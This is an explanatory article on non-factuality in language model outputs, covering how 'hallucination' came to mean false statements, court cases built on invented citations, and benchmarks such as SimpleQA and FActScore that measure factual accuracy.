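# Non-factuality in language model outputs: falsehoods, unjustifiable claims and contradictions of training data

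## What non-factuality is, and what a claim can be checked against

Non-factuality is a group of errors made by language models, which are computer programs that reply to text with more text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's statement is non-factual if it is false, if nobody could have adequate grounds to make it, or if it conflicts with the text the model learned from. Outside academia, people usually call all of these errors "hallucinations". Many researchers use the same word for a different error, a statement that the user's own document does not support, whether or not it is true.

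The two usages can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true. They agree on what the reply says and on the facts, and disagree only about what the reply should be checked against.

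### How a model comes to assert something

A language model learns facts through training; nobody writes them in by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the network makes mistakes. For a text model, the task is always to predict the next word from the words so far. The network learns about grammar, chemistry or the Nobel Prizes only because doing so helps with that prediction.

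Pre-training yields a "base model", which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a completion machine. It continues any document it is given, including a question. Developers then train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and reward it for responses that people prefer. When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the input and the parameters. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The draw is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, run the same loop for longer. No step in the loop checks a record of the facts, but some products connect the model to a search engine and add the pages it finds to the input.

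A language model's parameters hold a lot of factual information, but they don't have one entry per fact, as an encyclopedia does. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that a model uses different parameters for the same fact in different tasks, and cites earlier work in which just rewording the question changed the answer.

A model can also store a fact without being able to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer and had it either complete the statement or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without that text, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band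 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the right one is missing from the model's parameters.

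Language models produce wrong answers partly because they repeat mistakes in their training text. Huang and colleagues give the example of the common but false belief that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, when he actually improved on existing designs. An error of this kind is a learned falsehood. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none.

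Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting valid statements from erroneous ones. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and reject it otherwise. On a test set made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, the two tasks stand in this relation:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

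The full inequality subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays easily meet the first condition, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. No pattern links a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

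A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Developers train models to do this, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the mechanism in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" signal that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin, which is unknown to the model, leaves the circuit on. When the researchers artificially activated the signal, the model asserted, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also suppress the circuit wrongly without intervention, if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only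 a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so there may well be other mechanisms that produce invented answers.

### Claims and references

An output usually has to be split into claims before anyone can judge it. A claim is a single statement that can be judged true or false by itself. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model generates a sentence stating that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. The claim that he won the prize is false, since Jon Fosse won it, but the claim about what his novels explore is true. A hedge is part of the claim, so "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and need different checks.

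A reference is whatever one checks a claim against. Liu and colleagues judge a claim true, false or unknown only relative to a stated reference, which may be a database, a source document or a simulated world. Four references matter for language models. The world is the facts themselves, regardless of what anyone has written about them. The available grounds are the evidence on which someone could responsibly make the claim. The training data is the text the model learned from. The input is everything the model receives when it is used, including the question, any accompanying document and any page from a search.

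Non-factual outputs contain falsehoods or "other falsehood-like things", according to a September 2024 blog post by Scott Logic, a software consultancy. The post names two of these falsehood-like things, unjustifiable claims and claims that contradict the model's training data. A claim can therefore be checked against the world, the grounds for making it, and the training data. Non-factuality is probably the most common meaning of "hallucination" outside academic circles, according to the post. Language researchers had been using the word since about 2017.

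A falsehood is a claim that does not match the facts. An unjustifiable claim is one that the model asserts without adequate grounds, though it may be true. If one of DeepSeek's three guesses at Kalai's birthday had been correct, it would still have been groundless. An unverifiable claim is one that no available evidence confirms or refutes. A contradiction of the training data is a claim that conflicts with the training text. Such a claim can be true, because the training text contains mistakes.

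An output is unfaithful when it contradicts its input or adds statements the input does not support. Scott Logic gives the example of a meeting summary that includes events absent from the transcript. Researchers call the contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and the additions "extrinsic" hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that an addition is not necessarily a factual error, because it may be correct background information from elsewhere.

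Ji and colleagues also explain that the literature is confusing because researchers disagree about what "the facts" are. Some take them to be the source document, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues prefer to use "the facts" to mean knowledge of the world, which keeps the two apart. Huang and colleagues draw a similar distinction and place unverifiable claims under factuality. Their example is a reply claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". The tiger is a fabrication, meaning an invented detail, and there is no evidence that such an animal existed.

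### Five claims about Marie Curie

Suppose a user gives a model a note according to which Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911, and asks for a short profile. The note is wrong. Curie shared the Physics prize in 1903 and won the Chemistry prize alone in 1911, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Marie Curie*, a page on the prize's official website. The 1911 Physics laureate in Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 1911* is Wilhelm Wien. The model might write any of these claims:

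- (A) She won the Physics prize in 1911.
- (B) She was born in Warsaw.
- (C) She won the Chemistry prize in 1911.
- (D) Alone in her room on the eve of the ceremony, she said aloud that she would rather be in the laboratory.
- (E) She won the Peace Prize in 1911.

Claim D is made up for this example. Claim E is wrong. Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Peace Prize 1911* lists Tobias Asser and Alfred Fried as the winners.

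| Claim | The world | The available grounds | The training data (presumed) | The input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Physics, 1911 | False | Doubtful: the note against the public record | Conflicts | Supported |
| B: born in Warsaw | True | Adequate | Agrees | Unsupported |
| C: Chemistry, 1911 | True | Adequate | Agrees | Conflicts |
| D: the private remark | Unknown | None | Absent | Unsupported |
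| E: Peace, 1911 | False | None | Conflicts | Unsupported, and conflicts |

By these verdicts A, D and E are non-factual, while B, C, D and E are unfaithful to the note. The grounds for A depend on how much trust the note deserves. Someone with no other source might reasonably repeat the claim, but anyone with access to the Nobel records would have better evidence against it. The note doesn't strictly rule out a second prize in 1911, but a reader would take it to mean that the prize Curie won that year was the Physics prize, and C and E both conflict with that reading. D has no verdict when checked against the world because, although Curie either said it or didn't, no evidence settles which.

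Every entry in the training-data column is a presumption. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial models, and Calderon and colleagues had to design their tests around that fact. They drew on Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it. For the same reason, Curie's birthplace and prizes probably appear many times in a large model's training data. The data could still include a web page with the same mistake as the note. The absence of D is even harder to establish, since the remark could come from a novel or a school play.

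How a model handles a conflict between its input and what it learned in training partly determines which of the claims about 1911 it writes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines the simplest case, where the model receives one piece of text and nothing prompts it to recall what it learned. Four of the five models tested followed the text between 94% and 100% of the time, so a model given the note and a bare request for a profile is more likely to write A. Supplied text influences models even when it is irrelevant to the question. In work by Cheng and colleagues, cited in the same paper, six models disregarded the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases after an irrelevant passage.

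This behaviour is not reliable, though. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) discusses research on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads rely mainly on the input and others on what the parameters hold, but heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. A slightly different note might therefore lead the model to output C.

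A model could also write that, according to the note, Curie won the Physics prize in 1911. Unlike A, this is a claim about the note, and it is true.

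## How "hallucination" came to mean false statements outside academia

Computer scientists used the term "hallucination" decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In early work on text, it meant that a program had misread its input, while in work on images it meant a useful way of adding detail. Newspapers now commonly use it to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact, a sense that spread with conversational systems in the 2020s.

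### Early uses

*Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces the word to a 1982 technical report by John Tait about programs that summarise English text. Tait criticised FRUMP, an early text-reading program, for finding the text it expected "regardless of what the input text actually says", and called this fault "the hallucination of matches". His term describes a mismatch with the input. Tait thought it would probably be better for the system to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text, an early argument for abstention.

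Image researchers used "hallucination" for something they wanted. In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness set out to clean up pictures of fingerprints so that computers could match them more easily. Mjolsness planned to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a process the thesis called "hallucination". Mjolsness would then modify the network so that it turned a real print into a similar but cleaner one.

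The algorithm in *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 1999) learned how brightness usually changes from one point of a face to the next. It used this knowledge to combine as few as two or three small, coarse pictures of a face into one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote. A researcher who studies summaries might call these pixels unsupported additions, since the original pictures do not contain them, but Baker and Kanade set out to add them. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a review of how researchers define the word, describes hallucination in this setting as a valuable asset.

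The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied the word to a language model in a May 2015 blog post. The model had learned to predict the next character by training on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text. It generated a plausible Yahoo web address, which Karpathy explained "doesn't actually exist, the model just hallucinated it". The model had no source document to summarise or translate, so the only way to check the address was to see whether it existed.

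Such inventions amused Karpathy, and he did not treat them as a problem. In the same post, he captioned a page of meaningless but well-formatted mathematics "More hallucinated algebraic geometry". In another experiment, he trained the network on 8,000 baby names and had it generate more. About 90% of the generated names were not in the training data, and he printed only those, because their novelty made the experiment interesting.

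### From mistranslation to chatbot errors

In translation research, "hallucination" again meant a fault, and translations were again judged against the input. Maleki and colleagues begin their list of definitions with a 2017 paper by Koehn and Knowles, which describes translations that are fluent but entirely unrelated to the input. A 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, some of whom worked with Google, concerns translations with no remaining connection to the source text. According to Pearson, Lee's team warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a very incorrect translation.

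A translation should be judged against its source text, not against facts about the world. If a French sentence states that the Moon is made of cheese, a good English translation states the same falsehood. For similar reasons, researchers studying summaries, whose work a later section covers, judged them against the input.

This seems to have begun to change before ChatGPT existed, as some researchers moved towards defining hallucination as falsehood. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 definitions. Of the 18 dated 2017 to 2020, 15 compare the output with its input or source. Of the 14 dated 2021, only seven do, while five others concern false or incorrect content or a mismatch with the real world. At least three of those five came from work on systems that answer questions or hold conversations. These numbers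 are small, and the list paraphrases many of the definitions.

Meta, which owns Facebook, released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021 and warned that it was prone to hallucinations, which the company defined as "confident statements that are not true". On 15 November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a warning that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". In one case Galactica cited a fictitious paper and attributed it to a real researcher. Meta withdrew the model after two days of criticism.

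Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination from outside computer science that predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. After the release, researchers in medicine, law and other fields began to define the term, as did journalists and dictionary editors.

| Date | Who | Definition | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Meta | "confident statements that are not true" | The world |
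| February 2023 | The Verge, a technology news site | "making up information" | The available grounds, and by implication the world |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty" | The world and the available grounds |
| May 2023 | CNBC, a business news channel | "fabricating information entirely, but behaving as if spouting facts" | The world and the available grounds |
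| 2023 | Cambridge Dictionary | An AI that hallucinates "produces false information" | The world |
| July 2024 | NIST, the US standards agency | "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" | Mainly the world |

The definitions cover the same typical cases but differ on some errors. A model that repeats the myth about Edison and the light bulb produces false information, so it hallucinates in the Cambridge Dictionary's sense. The Verge's phrase fits this case badly, because the model learned the myth from its training text and did not make it up. Meta, CNBC and NIST also mention confidence, so under their wording a false statement that the model marks as a guess might not count as a hallucination.

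NIST's definition comes from guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. The agency's own term is "confabulation", and it gives "hallucinations" as a colloquial name. Like the dictionary's definition, NIST's is based on falsehood, but its fuller explanation also covers output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts something the model wrote earlier, which includes some of what researchers call unfaithfulness.

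### Why the public meaning settled on falsehood

A translator or summariser starts with a source and can compare the output with it. Someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opens, or whether two medicines are safe together, has often supplied only the question, which is a poor reference for checking the answer. If a user asks where Marie Curie was born and supplies no document, the input does not support any answer, including the correct one, Warsaw. The user therefore cannot distinguish the correct answer from a wrong one by checking whether the input supports it.

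Users cannot easily tell whether a claim contradicts the training data or is unjustifiable, because they cannot see the data and rarely know what an answer was based on. They may never notice a lucky guess, since it works as well for them as a well-founded answer, whereas a false answer can cost them money.

Air Canada's support chatbot gave a customer the false answer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after booking. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages and rejected its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The customer's complaint did not depend on whether the chatbot had received the policy as input, had learned an older version in training or had made one up.

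Readers can also see an error simply as a false statement even when the model had a source. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. According to the editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the remark came from an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that the tool had presented as a quotation. A researcher with access to the tool's input could have checked the summary against it, but the newspaper's readers saw only the quotation, so for them the error was that Poilievre had not said those words.

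Karpathy returned to the word in December 2023, in a comment that Willison (2023) also reproduced. "Hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do," he wrote, but people apply the label only when the output is "deemed factually incorrect". On this account, the public use of the word describes an outcome, and the same process may produce both true and false answers.

### Invented court cases

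The best-known hallucinations are citations of court cases that never took place. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer relying on them. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research. Their filing cited, with quotations, at least six decisions that no court had issued, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

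In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The natural reference for a legal citation is the world, because the citation fails if no court made the decision. The judge would have learned little by comparing ChatGPT's output with its input, because the lawyers had used it to find cases they did not already have.

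The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of legal decisions. A decision is normally included only if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated content. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

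The rate of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools. He also concludes that there are not many cases, "all things considered". A hallucination rate cannot be calculated from the database, because it does not count the court filings in which people used AI without such an error.

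Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), those caught were most often using chatbots. A person without a lawyer may have no subscription to a legal database and little practice in checking citations. Even the lawyers in *Mata* explained that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The people most likely to ask a chatbot for a precedent may therefore be among those least able to recognize a false one.

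Charlotin uses "hallucination" for more than invented cases. The entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven instances of misrepresented case law. Social Science Space published an analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025 in which fabricated citations were the most frequent type, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. A misrepresented precedent is a real decision that the filing describes incorrectly. If the user had pasted the decision into the chatbot, the description would also be unfaithful to the input. All three types are falsehoods, which may be why lawyers and journalists use one word for them. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), for example, uses the word in its headline for precedents "dreamt up by AI".

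### Glue on pizza and a film that does not exist

An invented case is false and has no source, but some false outputs do have one. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. People quickly traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit about 11 years earlier. Many people called the advice a hallucination, but Google replied that its overviews generally did not "hallucinate" and blamed their errors on other causes, such as misread language on web pages and a shortage of good pages on some topics.

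The advice is factually wrong, since glue is not a sensible ingredient. It is harder to judge whether the overview was faithful to its input. It repeated the Reddit post's recommendation, but the post was a joke, and a careful summary would have made that clear. Whether the overview counts as faithful or as a misreading depends on whether the reader takes the post's tone into account.

A search for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* gave a clearer example in December 2024. Google's overview presented a nonexistent film, *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, as real, with a plot, two directors and a release date that had already passed. Willison repeated the search and found that the details came from a website where fans publish their own ideas for sequels.

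Some readers objected to the verb in the title of Willison's post, "Google search hallucinates Encanto 2". They argued that the model had done its job by summarising the pages that Google supplied. Willison accepted that this was not a classic hallucination, in which a model produces incorrect information purely from its weights. But he still applied the word to Google's product as a whole, because the product was "making statements about the world that are not true".

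Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check information online, thinks this broad usage has made the word "nearly worthless". In a passage that Willison quoted in September 2025, Caulfield recalls that the word first described models making up claims that neither appeared in any known source material nor followed from it. Later, people began to call "any error or imperfect summary" a hallucination. The passage arose from a question about whether a photograph of a woman named Shirley Slade was authentic. Google's AI search usually handled a common piece of misinformation about the photograph correctly, but sometimes repeated it. Willison agreed with Caulfield and pointed out that the wrong answers had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong.

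Caulfield's history fits Karpathy's Yahoo address well but fits the earlier work on text less well, since Tait was already using the word in 1982 for a program that misread its input. The practical objection, which does not depend on the history, is that someone who hears only that a system "hallucinated" cannot tell which remedy to try. If the answer was made up, they need to check whether any source exists, whereas if it repeats misinformation, they need a better source. For the second problem, Caulfield recommended follow-up prompts, such as asking for the evidence for and against a claim.

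### How common the public meaning is

A Scott Logic post called non-factuality "probably" the most common meaning of the word in non-academic circles, but gave no figures. The dictionary definition is some evidence for the claim, because lexicographers base entries on recorded usage. Maleki and colleagues note that searches for "hallucinate" on Dictionary.com rose by 46% in a year, though a search shows only that someone looked the word up.

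Maleki and colleagues also examined five press articles. CNBC, the New York Times and CNN used "hallucination" for false or invented answers. A Forbes article used it for unrealistic ideas about building human-level AI, and another New York Times article traced the word's history in the newspaper. These five articles were hand-picked, so they cannot show how the press as a whole uses the word.

The most detailed evidence is about how researchers use the term. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 peer-reviewed papers on hallucination in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and found 31 different ways of framing the term. Only 44 papers defined it, while 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 tried to measure hallucination without defining it. The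 preferred meaning also varied with the task. Papers on summaries mostly compared the output with the source, whereas papers on conversational systems, the largest group, also counted statements that conflicted with facts about the world.

The same team surveyed 171 people who worked with language models or used them in research. About 77% were academics and 21% came from industry. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of the models. When asked for definitions, most respondents described a failure of factuality or of faithfulness to the input. One academic wrote, "When the model confidently states something that is not true". The survey may have influenced these answers, because a question about how often respondents encountered hallucinated content described it as factually incorrect or unrelated to the input. Respondents who read that question first could have repeated its description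 in their definitions.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left the public's view of hallucination to future work. To settle the matter, a survey would have to ask people about cases where the standards conflict. For example, it could show them a summary containing a true statement that isn't in the original document, and ask whether the model hallucinated. Newspaper reports of invented court cases can't be used to tell which standard people apply, because an invented case counts as a hallucination by every standard a reader might have in mind.

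Scott Logic also claimed that academics most often mean something like unfaithfulness, but this now looks less secure than its claim about the public. Of the 333 definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected, only 23 came from work on translation or summaries, where a source is always present. Another 170 came from papers about health or academic work. They had ChatGPT extract the main points of each group, and in both it listed departures from factual accuracy first and also included departures from the context. The method is crude and the collection ends in October 2023, but the results suggest that many academics outside computer science had adopted the public's meaning within a year of ChatGPT's release.

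## The view that the error is falsehood about the world

On this view, an output is at fault if and only if it contains a false claim, regardless of where the claim came from. Writing that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw is not an error, even if the user's note never mentioned her birthplace, but copying the wrong prize from the note is.

The best argument for the view is how people use the answers. If a voter asks a chatbot when registration closes and gets the wrong date, they may miss the election, even if the model copied the date correctly from an old web page. Huang and colleagues similarly put factual errors at the centre of their classification because people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and the chatbots' faults mostly show up as wrong facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, add that factual errors tend to do more damage in practical use than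 the other kinds.

Checking whether a claim is true also requires no access to the model. A charity or a newspaper can do it with only the output and a good record of the facts, whereas checking whether a claim contradicts the training data requires that data, which the leading developers keep private. The same truth check applies to any system, with or without a search engine, and to human experts.

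Few researchers define the error as falsehood about the world alone. Zhang and colleagues define "fact-conflicting hallucination" as content that is inconsistent with established world knowledge or that such knowledge cannot verify. They list it beside conflicts with the user's input and with the model's own earlier text, but devote most of their survey to it. Huang and colleagues also keep a separate category for unfaithfulness. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact scores chatbots on five criteria, the first of which is factuality. The dictionary and company definitions of "hallucination" come closer than any of these to making truth the only test.

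### Kinds of falsehood

Huang and colleagues divide factual contradictions by which part of the claim is wrong. In a wrong-entity error, the model names the wrong person or thing, as when it credits Thomas Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell with the telephone. In a wrong-relation error, the model names the right people and things but misstates the connection between them, as in the myth that Edison invented the light bulb.

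The division between wrong entities and wrong relations is not always clear. Zhang and colleagues' example of a factual error is a model's answer that the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was Urraca of Castile. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, so the answer names the wrong entity. But Urraca was Afonso's wife, so the answer could equally be giving the wrong relation between the right two people. It is false either way, and the difference matters mainly to someone trying to work out what went wrong inside the model.

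Some false claims used to be true. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave the threshold for declaring donations to political parties as £7,500, which was correct until it rose to £11,180 in November 2023. Outdated facts are a problem for developers because the training text may contain many correct statements of the old figure and few of the new one.

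A fabricated claim has no true version to replace it with. When the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to five AI tools, ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist. Someone checking that claim would search for the product and fail to find it, which is weaker evidence than finding a page that contradicts the claim. Both surveys also count unverifiable claims as factual errors, a choice discussed in the next section.

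A model can also accept a falsehood that the user supplied. In Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, researchers asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered without pointing out the mistake. Such advice could lead someone to break the limit even if every sentence about shares and savings rates were true, because the answer takes the false figure for granted. A checker who looks only at what the answer states will miss the error.

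### Grading a short answer

The simplest way to measure falsehood is to ask questions that have one short, settled answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 such questions. A human trainer wrote each question and its answer, with a web page to support it, and a second trainer answered without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers agreed, the answer was one that should not change over time, and at least one OpenAI model had got the question wrong. The last condition makes the test harder than everyday use.

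Another language model does the grading. It receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and chooses one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even with some hedging.
- **Not attempted:** the reply neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

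In one sample question, the task is to name the Dutch player who scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that Virgil van Dijk probably scored too counts as incorrect, even though the second name is marked as uncertain. This rule stops a model from earning points by listing several candidates, but it also treats "probably X" the same as "X".

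The third grade is necessary because a model can avoid stating falsehoods by not answering. How abstentions are counted affects the result. When OpenAI published the test, its model GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and did not attempt 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt 35.0%. Claude's hallucination rate was far lower than GPT-4o's over all questions (36% against 61%), but the rates were closer over the questions each model attempted (56% against 61%). Both models are long out of date, but anyone who reports such a rate still has to choose a denominator.

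Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google revised the test in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They cut it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, evening out the topics and dealing with cases where sources disagreed. They also set acceptable ranges for numerical answers, so that a small rounding error wouldn't count as a falsehood.

### Grading a long answer

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade for the whole text would hide most of what a reader wants to know. Min, Krishna and colleagues addressed this in *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, and then followed four steps:

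1. Split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Retrieve passages about the person from Wikipedia.
3. Judge whether the passages support each statement.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total.

The result is the text's precision, and the average over many texts is the model's FActScore. The average excludes replies in which the model declines to answer. In the original study, with human judges, ChatGPT scored 58%. The team also built an automatic version because human checking cost about $4 per biography.

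Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their checker, SAFE, also uses a language model to split the text into claims, but then rewrites each claim to make sense by itself. For example, "She was born there" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". SAFE discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs a series of Google searches and checks whether the results support the claim. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human judges on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 of them, so the human verdicts were not a very reliable standard either.

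The search step matters a great deal. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 when they judged claims only from their built-in knowledge. Letting them reason first helped little, while giving them high-quality evidence selected in advance helped much more. A model that grades claims from memory may share the mistakes of the model it is grading.

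Precision has an obvious weakness. A model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall, which asks how many supported facts the answer contains compared with a target number K that a reader might want. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

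F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the evidence supports 15 of them. Its precision is 15/20, or 0.75. With a target of 32 supported facts, its recall is 15/32, or about 0.47, and F1, which combines the two, is about 0.58. The table compares this answer with a shorter one that contains no errors.

| Answer | Precision | Recall (K = 32) | F1 (K = 32) | F1 (K = 10) |
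|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 claims supported | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The answer with five unsupported claims beats the flawless one when the target is 32 and loses when it is 10, although the truth of each answer is the same in both cases. The target reflects how much a reader wants to be told, and someone who holds that falsehood is the only error has no way to set it. Zhang and colleagues treat such shortcomings as separate problems. Their examples include a model that gives the capital of France as "The capital of a European country", which is true but useless.

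### What splitting can do to a claim

All these scores depend on first splitting the text into claims, which can change what the text asserts. For example, the sentence "According to a popular myth, Vikings wore horned helmets" is true. If the splitter turns it into "Vikings wore horned helmets", the checker will correctly find that claim false and lower the score of an accurate text.

Losing a qualifier can also hide an error. Curie shared the Physics prize in 1903, so the sentence "Curie won the 1903 Physics prize without sharing it" is false. A splitter that returns only "Curie won the 1903 Physics prize" turns the false sentence into a true claim. Keeping the qualifier fixes this case, but hedged claims are harder to check, because "some historians doubt that X happened" has to be checked against what historians think, not just against evidence about X.

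A text can be false as a whole even when each of its claims is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied biographies that mix up people who share a name. One sentence may be true of a footballer and the next of a politician, so each claim is supported by some source, but the text describes a person who never existed. Such a text can still get a high FActScore.

The size of the pieces also affects the score. If a text has one true sentence and one false one, its precision is 0.5. If the splitter breaks the true sentence into four claims and leaves the false one whole, precision rises to 0.8. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that FActScore's results depend on the method of splitting. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same splitting method, and even then a model that writes long,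 dense sentences may score differently from one that writes short ones.

### Full Fact's checks of chatbots

Benchmarks such as SimpleQA use questions that researchers picked for being hard to answer but easy to grade. In 2026, two groups tested chatbots on questions closer to those the public asks.

Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of them, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The benchmark covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Besides factuality, the charity scored whether answers were transparent about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on civic questions.

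Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were outdated policies or figures presented as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. The second fault is hard to grade as simply true or false, because "Prescriptions are free" is true for a reader in Wales and false for one in England, and the model often has no information about where the reader lives.

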